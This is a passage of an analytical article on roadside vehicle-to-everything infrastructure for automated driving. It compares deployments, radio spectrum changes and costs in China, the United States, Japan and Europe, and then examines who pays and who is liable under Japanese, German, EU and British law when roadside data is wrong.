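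In October, Li Keqiang of Tsinghua University, a leading figure in the policy, said roadside equipment had covered about 32,000 km of road by July. Zhang Yipeng (2026), in *“车路云一体化”产业链初成*, reports that 22 companies, up from 15, had joined a common development effort and were testing 21 vehicle models. The companies include BYD, Xiaomi and Toyota. The first features are due to reach production cars in 2026 through apps and dashboard screens. Links to the cars' driving systems are planned for 2027, so most of the Chinese network does not yet provide evidence about automated driving.

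A national project that began in Changsha on 30 November 2026 could provide some evidence. According to Hunan Daily's *一项国家重点研发计划落地长沙* (2026), the plan is to test about 10,000 vehicles with cooperative driver assistance, 1,000 automated vehicles and 100 that drive in close groups on highways. Together they should cover more than 55.5 million km, an average of about 5,000 km each.

That distance may still be too short to measure a change in crashes. Suppose that vehicles have one injury crash per million km and use roadside data for half the distance. If the data had no effect, each half would have about 28 crashes. A 20% reduction would mean 22 instead of 28, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The automated vehicles alone would have only about five crashes in total, so near misses and delays would be more informative for them.

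### The United States changes radios

The 2024 American plan's targets for 2028 include V2X on 20% of the main highway network and at 25% of the signalized intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas. By 2036, it aims for 75% of the nation's intersections. It contains no mandate and no dedicated funding. In 2023, the government withdrew a proposal to require V2X radios in new cars.

Actual programs are much smaller. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) describes a $60 million federal program in Arizona, Texas and Utah. The Texas and Utah sites demonstrated their systems in July and August, using vehicles with factory-installed radios. At Maryland's price, $60 million would equip about 700 intersections. Chace told the Senate in June that American projects remain fragmented because they lack long-term funding and common technology, and public agencies' purchasing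 rules suit roads and bridges better than software.

Cities that installed roadside equipment early also have to change radio technology. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave 45 of the 75 MHz reserved for vehicle communication to other uses. Its *Second Report and Order* (2024) set the rules for moving the remaining 30 MHz from DSRC, the older technology, to C-V2X, the cellular one. Permission for DSRC roadside units ends on 14 December 2026, according to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025). Owners get no compensation, as Fitzgerald and Harper explain in a legal summary.

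Las Vegas, for instance, reported about 170 DSRC units at $6,500 to $7,000 each in the survey of state agencies, or over $1.1 million in total. The national loss is limited by how little DSRC was deployed over two decades, which the FCC describes as "extremely sparse" deployment. Poles, cables and sensors also remain useful. Roadside radios account for only about 15% of infrastructure costs, according to an older expert estimate from the National Academies.

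### Japan and Europe choose selectively

Japan's existing vehicle radio system at 760 MHz has a band only 9 MHz wide. Some planned forms of cooperative driving need at least 20 MHz, according to SIP-adus. New rules to open part of the 5.9 GHz band took effect on 30 January 2026, according to the communications ministry (MIC, 2026). Broadcasters use these frequencies for fixed links, and MIC has given them until 31 March 2031 to leave. Carmakers may therefore have to support both bands for several years. The chipmaker Qualcomm has said it will add the 760 MHz band to its 5.9 GHz chips, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm to add Japanese V2X frequency to Snapdragon auto chips*.

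Prefectural police run the existing 760 MHz roadside units, and the industry group ITS Japan says the rollout of these units has stalled. MIC (2025) proposed letting private operators hold licences as well, but more operators will not help if the service loses money. Mitsubishi Research Institute (2026), in a briefing on public trials of Level 4 communication, says the previous year's tests showed that the technology works to some extent but left questions about operation and cost.

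Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) is also cautious. Its *Key Points for the Utilization of Automated Driving Technology in Urban Spaces* (2025) warns that investing in infrastructure up front may be hard while the technology's progress is difficult to predict. The ministry expects automation to start with public transport in limited areas, where roadside equipment would supply information "as needed".

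The European Union's 2020 spectrum decision reserves frequencies around 5.9 GHz for transport safety and allows two radio standards, the Wi-Fi-based ITS-G5 and C-V2X. Early users therefore don't have to switch, but the two standards are incompatible, so a city that wants to reach every connected car has to pay for both.

Europe is also unlikely to equip every road. An older article in ITS International put the cost of covering the whole major road network at €70 billion and called this too expensive to be practical. A more recent EU project developed tools to help road operators decide where to invest. CCAM, the European partnership for automated mobility, reports that the project tested its methods at seven sites in France, Spain and Latvia before its final event in December 2025. CCAM says the results confirmed infrastructure's "critical role", but its summary gives no figures for costs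 or benefits.

### The case for leaving it to the car

The strongest argument against building roadside equipment on a large scale is that driverless taxis from companies such as Waymo and Zoox carry passengers in ordinary traffic without depending on it. Even Chace, whose association promotes roadside technology, treats automated vehicles as ready and asks Congress for national safety rules, not for roadside equipment to make the vehicles work.

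When a carmaker improves its cars' sensors and software, the improvements work on every road where the cars drive. By July, 70.5% of the new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 already had Level 2 driver assistance, and 34.2% had a version that follows a navigation route. If onboard systems keep improving, the extra benefit of a roadside unit could shrink before the unit pays for itself.

Existing projects give the skeptics more evidence. Shiyuan's *2025车路云一体化年终总结* (2025), a trade review based on interviews with ten Chinese specialists, reports paused projects and idle equipment. A medium-sized pilot costs tens of millions of yuan a year to run, and carmakers show little interest in subscribing. Most of the specialists manage such projects, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problems.

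Yao Danya of Tsinghua University says roadside data is not yet accurate or stable enough to control vehicles directly. A Chinese standard calls for position errors of at most 0.5 m and detection of at least 99% of objects, so a unit that meets it could still miss one pedestrian in 100. Actual performance varies with weather and poor installation.

Li replies that vehicle-road-cloud integration extends onboard intelligence rather than competing with it. This is reasonable as engineering, because a car's cameras cannot see through buildings. It does not settle the economic question, because roadside equipment could complement onboard systems and still cost more than the value it adds.

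The same sensors can also improve signal timing, which benefits every vehicle, not only the 20% that are connected. Wuxi has connected more than 4,000 signalized intersections, and the head of a company involved told Shiyuan that capacity at peak times rose by 17%. The review does not explain how the company measured the gain, and a city could improve its signals without sending object lists to cars. Still, a project that pays for its sensors through traffic management would need to justify only the added cost of the radio.

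### Three places to test the argument

The worked example suggests that a roadside sensor at a blind intersection is worth its cost where crashes are frequent, especially if the warnings also reach human drivers. It is rarely worth the cost if it only saves cautious automated cars a second. Cheaper measures should come first in the comparison. Trimming a hedge or lowering the speed limit helps all vehicles, including those without a radio.

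**Buses on a fixed route** avoid the adoption problem because the operator can equip every bus that needs the data, but the time savings alone are modest. A bus that makes 60 turns a day at one intersection would save 27 hours a year, based on the 4.5 seconds saved per turn in CooL4's simulation.

Running the bus without a driver would be worth much more. Three equipped intersections would cost about $60,000 a year by the estimate above. A bus that runs 12 hours a day needs 4,380 hours of driving a year, which costs $131,000 at $30 an hour. If driverless operation depends on the roadside data, the equipment pays for itself as long as remote supervision and other added costs stay below $71,000 a year. If the bus could manage the route with its own sensors, or still needs an attendant on board, most of this benefit disappears.

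At **motorway merges**, roadside equipment that forecasts gaps could help 20% of merging vehicles, because only the merging car has to be connected. Arranging a gap with a particular vehicle on the main road requires both vehicles to be connected, which reduces the share to 4%. The forecasts are also least reliable in congestion, when they would be most useful. Roadside units are therefore easier to justify at a few entrances with poor visibility than along a whole motorway. USDOT (2023) estimates that a continuous radio network costs $20,000 to $36,500 per kilometer over ten years, depending on whether it needs a new wireless connection.

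### Who pays?

In the United States, state and local governments pay to build and run roadside equipment, with some federal grants, while carmakers decide whether to put radios in their cars. Each side has a reason to wait for the other, because a carmaker gains little from adding radios if few intersections are equipped, and a city gains little from equipping intersections if few cars have radios.

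Chinese cities have broken this deadlock by building first, mostly with public money, and some are now looking for customers. A company in Shanghai told Shiyuan that it had signed contracts with two firms to supply data to more than 100,000 connected vehicles. The review gives no prices, so it is unclear how much of the running cost the contracts cover.

The incentives are simplest where one organization, such as a bus company, port or factory, owns the vehicles and also benefits from the roadside equipment. On public roads, much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing for the service, including cyclists who avoid injury. That is a good reason for public funding, provided the authority compares the equipment with other ways of preventing the same crashes.

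### Who is liable when the data is wrong?

Suppose a roadside unit reports that a crossing is empty, so an automated bus speeds up its turn and injures a cyclist whom the sensors missed. Hiroaki Takada of Nagoya University (2023) raised this problem at a symposium on the liability of automated vehicles but did not resolve it. Existing laws mostly cover who compensates the cyclist first, and give less guidance on how the bus operator, the manufacturer and the roadside operator should then divide the cost.

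In **Japan**, the Automobile Liability Security Act requires whoever operates the bus to compensate the cyclist. The operator can avoid liability only by proving three things: that it and any driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. The false report might help prove the second, but the operator would still have to show that a bus that speeds up because of a single false report is not defective.

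The bus operator or its insurer could then seek a contribution from the roadside operator. If the roadside operator is a public body, the State Redress Act makes it liable for defects in how it installed or managed a public facility. If it is a private company, the Civil Code would normally apply. MIC's proposal to license private operators could therefore change the legal basis of a claim as well as who maintains the equipment. Mitsubishi Research Institute's 2026 briefing gives priority to trials that clarify how the parties should divide responsibility and costs.

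In Germany, the Road Traffic Act makes the vehicle's keeper liable even without fault, except in force majeure. A false roadside message would probably not count as force majeure, because the bus was designed to rely on such messages. The keeper's insurer would pay and could try to recover money from others. A claim against a public authority generally requires proof that its staff negligently breached an official duty. That may be hard to prove if they maintained the unit properly and the software missed the cyclist.

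The manufacturer may also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It also covers some digital services that a product needs to function, if they are under the manufacturer's control. These could include a data feed that a carmaker selects and builds into its driving system, but probably not a city's broadcast that any passing car can use.

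**Great Britain** gives victims the most direct route to compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against anyone else responsible, which could include the roadside operator.

Under all three systems, the cyclist does not have to identify which sensor, radio or software failed before getting compensation. The later dispute would depend on records of what the unit detected, what it sent and what the bus did with the message. A digital signature can prove which unit sent the report, but not why the cyclist was missing from it. Without an agreement on who bears the risk of such omissions, a roadside operator may offer its data only as advice, which gives a carmaker little reason to let a vehicle drive faster based on it.
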